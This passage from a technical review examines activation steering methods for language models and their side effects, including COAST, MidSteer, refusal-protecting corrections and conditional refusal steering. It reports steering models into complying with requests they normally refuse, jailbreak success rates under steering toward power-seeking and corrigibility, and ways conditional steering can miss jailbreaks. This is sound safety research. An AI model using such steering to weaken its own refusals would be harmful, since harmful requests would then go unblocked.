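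*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports more positive results for the same five traits. It trains the steering vectors in sequence, so that each one accounts for the shift caused by the earlier ones, and reports independent control of several traits. But it uses matrices of cosines between vectors to show reduced interference, and Bhandari and colleagues found large cross-effects even when such cosines were zero.

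Duan's approximation helps explain the failure. A small push p changes behavior j by roughly gⱼ·p, where gⱼ is the gradient of behavior j. The correction makes p perpendicular to the steering direction dⱼ, but gⱼ may point in a different direction, so the push can still change behavior j.

In the two-direction example, let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.7, 0.71). The corrected push is then (1, −0.98). Suppose g₂ = (0.2, 1). Steering along d₂ increases behavior 2 by 0.85, so d₂ is a good steering direction. Ordinary steering along d₁ raises behavior 2 by only 0.2, but after the overlap with d₂ is removed, the corrected push lowers it by 0.78. The same mechanism could have contributed to the drop in spillover below 50 percent in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

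A correction could instead use estimates of gⱼ, such as those implied by Ong and colleagues' forecaster, but the forecaster's predictions are rough. Even exact gradients would work only for small pushes, because the later layers are nonlinear. Pan and colleagues put the limit of the linear approximation at about 1 percent of the activation's length, and their own pushes were about 15 percent. Later layers also respond to directions that aren't on the list, and G contains no information about those.

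### Keeping the whole disturbance small

A developer who can't list every behavior worth protecting might instead try to disturb the activations as little as possible. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the cost of moving an activation from h to x as

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. A move costs more along directions in which activations are usually large. For instance, if Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the moves (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1) are equally long, but the first costs 0.13 and the second 0.37.

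COAST changes an activation h while keeping its length fixed and setting its cosine similarity with the steering direction to a chosen value. It searches for the activation with the lowest penalty that meets both conditions. If every direction is penalized equally, the result is a plain rotation of h toward the steering direction.

The researchers used COAST to make four models comply with requests they would normally refuse, and measured the damage on six short tests of knowledge and reasoning. COAST was up to 20 percent more accurate than ordinary addition at the same level of compliance. But addition also changes the activation's length, which a plain rotation avoids without any weighting. Compared with that rotation, and averaged over tests and steering strengths, the accuracy was:

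| Model | Plain rotation | COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 71.88% | 72.17% |

The largest difference is a third of a point, and COAST is ahead in two of the four models. Each test has only 100 questions. The weighting therefore had no clear benefit, and most of the gain over addition probably comes from preserving the activation's length.

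Nguyen and colleagues also found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their cost measure and accuracy in the Qwen model. But the comparison mixes weak and strong steering, and stronger steering both raises this measure and lowers accuracy, so a simpler measure of steering strength might correlate with accuracy just as well. All six tests cover capabilities, which steering usually damages least, and none covers social behavior or moral judgment.

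Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, apply the same principle of minimal change to replacing one concept with another. The usual way to switch a concept is to reflect the activation:

h' = h − 2(v·h)v

They prove that reflection reverses the concept's covariance with the smallest possible mean squared change if the activations are white, and they derive a general solution for other cases. In the earlier LEACE example, x₁ and x₂ each had variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and only x₁ covaried with gender. Reflection produces (−x₁, x₂), a mean squared change of 4. The general solution produces (x₂ − x₁, x₂), which also fully reverses the covariance but with a mean squared change of 3.

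This solution assumes that every example has either the concept or its opposite, and it turns each into the other. MidSteer requires neither, so a developer can turn one concept into another without also doing the reverse. Gaintseva and colleagues report better control and fewer side effects than with existing methods, in both language models and image generators. But their mathematical guarantee applies to the average squared change in the activations, not to any particular behavior. A small change along a direction that matters for refusal could do more harm than a large change along one that doesn't affect later layers.

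### Protecting refusals by name

Another approach is to pick one behavior and protect it. In 2025, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues used this approach to reduce false refusals of harmless questions. They found a direction for false refusals, removed its component along the direction for proper refusals, and ablated what was left. This reduced false refusals while largely preserving safety and general ability. The protection depends on a single direction representing proper refusal, which later evidence of several refusal directions makes doubtful.

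Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, show how little one known direction can protect. They steered three models toward corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, then sent them harmful requests, both plainly and in six kinds of jailbreak. The average success rates of these requests were:

| Intervention | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 14 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
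|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector without a learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

As in the earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, removing the refusal direction helped only modestly. Li and Kasneci therefore train a unit vector r for each steering vector v, subtract the part of v along r, and restore the original length:

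v* = c[v − (r·v)r], with c chosen so that v* is as long as v

r is trained to make refusal words as likely as possible on harmful prompts, under two limits. The model's outputs on prompts about the target behavior must stay close to its outputs under the original vector, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. Whenever r breaks a limit, the training puts more weight on that limit.

The corrected vectors retained most of the intended effect, from an average of 88 percent of the original in the larger Qwen model to 113 percent in Llama. They also protected the models against jailbreaks that were not in the training, which used plain requests and three fixed jailbreak templates. The other three jailbreaks in the test came from automated searches. At 1.5 times the main steering strength, the original vectors raised the success rate of one automated attack on the larger Qwen model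 by 47.7 points, while the corrected ones raised it by 1.4.

Averaged over the three steered behaviors, the corrected vectors raised no attack's success rate more than 4.6 points above the unsteered model's. But when Li and Kasneci steered Llama toward corrigibility at the same high strength, the corrected vector still raised one attack's success rate by 12.5 points, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

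The method protected harmless requests only when its training included them. With both limits in place, steering Llama toward corrigibility lowered its false refusals by 1.8 points. Without the limit on false refusals, they rose by 13.2 points, and without either limit they rose by 50.4. The training did not set a similar limit for mathematical ability, and the method did not restore it. The original corrigibility vector cut Llama's score on math word problems by 6.8 points, and the corrected vector cut it by 6.7.

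Removing a direction learned for other behaviors from a new steering vector also only partly prevents the vector from increasing attack success. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for the three behaviors and removed that average from a sycophancy vector in the smaller Qwen model. The increase in attack success fell from 10.6 to 4.7 points. Using a direction trained for the sycophancy vector itself lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered level, but training one takes about 90 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

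Li and Kasneci also tested conciseness in the same model. Ordinary steering raised attack success by 8.0 points, while the corrected vector lowered it by 12.3 points and shortened the replies just as much. This is good evidence that conciseness need not make a model less safe. But they did not measure whether the shorter replies sounded less expert, the loss Cho and colleagues found.

### Steering only when a condition holds

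Conditional steering keeps the steering direction unchanged but applies it only to some prompts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues developed a version of it in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2025). Their method compares a prompt's activations with a vector that represents a condition, such as a request for hate speech, and adds the refusal direction only if the match is close enough.

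If the condition doesn't hold, the model runs unmodified, so every cross-effect on that prompt is zero, including effects on behaviors nobody thought to list. The other methods can't guarantee this. Steering can still do damage on ordinary prompts when the condition wrongly holds. For example, if steering lowers expertise by 0.5 points and the condition wrongly holds for 3 percent of ordinary prompts, the average loss across all ordinary prompts is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 points.

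Conditional steering has the same cross-effects as ordinary steering on prompts that meet the condition, so it has no advantage for a developer who wants every reply to be concise. Lee and colleagues judged their method mainly by how often models refused harmful and harmless prompts, so it is unclear what else changes in the replies it steers.

A condition built from plainly worded requests could also miss a jailbreak whose activations resemble those of a harmless request, as they did in Goyal and Daumé's Qwen model. The model would then answer the jailbreak without the added push toward refusal.
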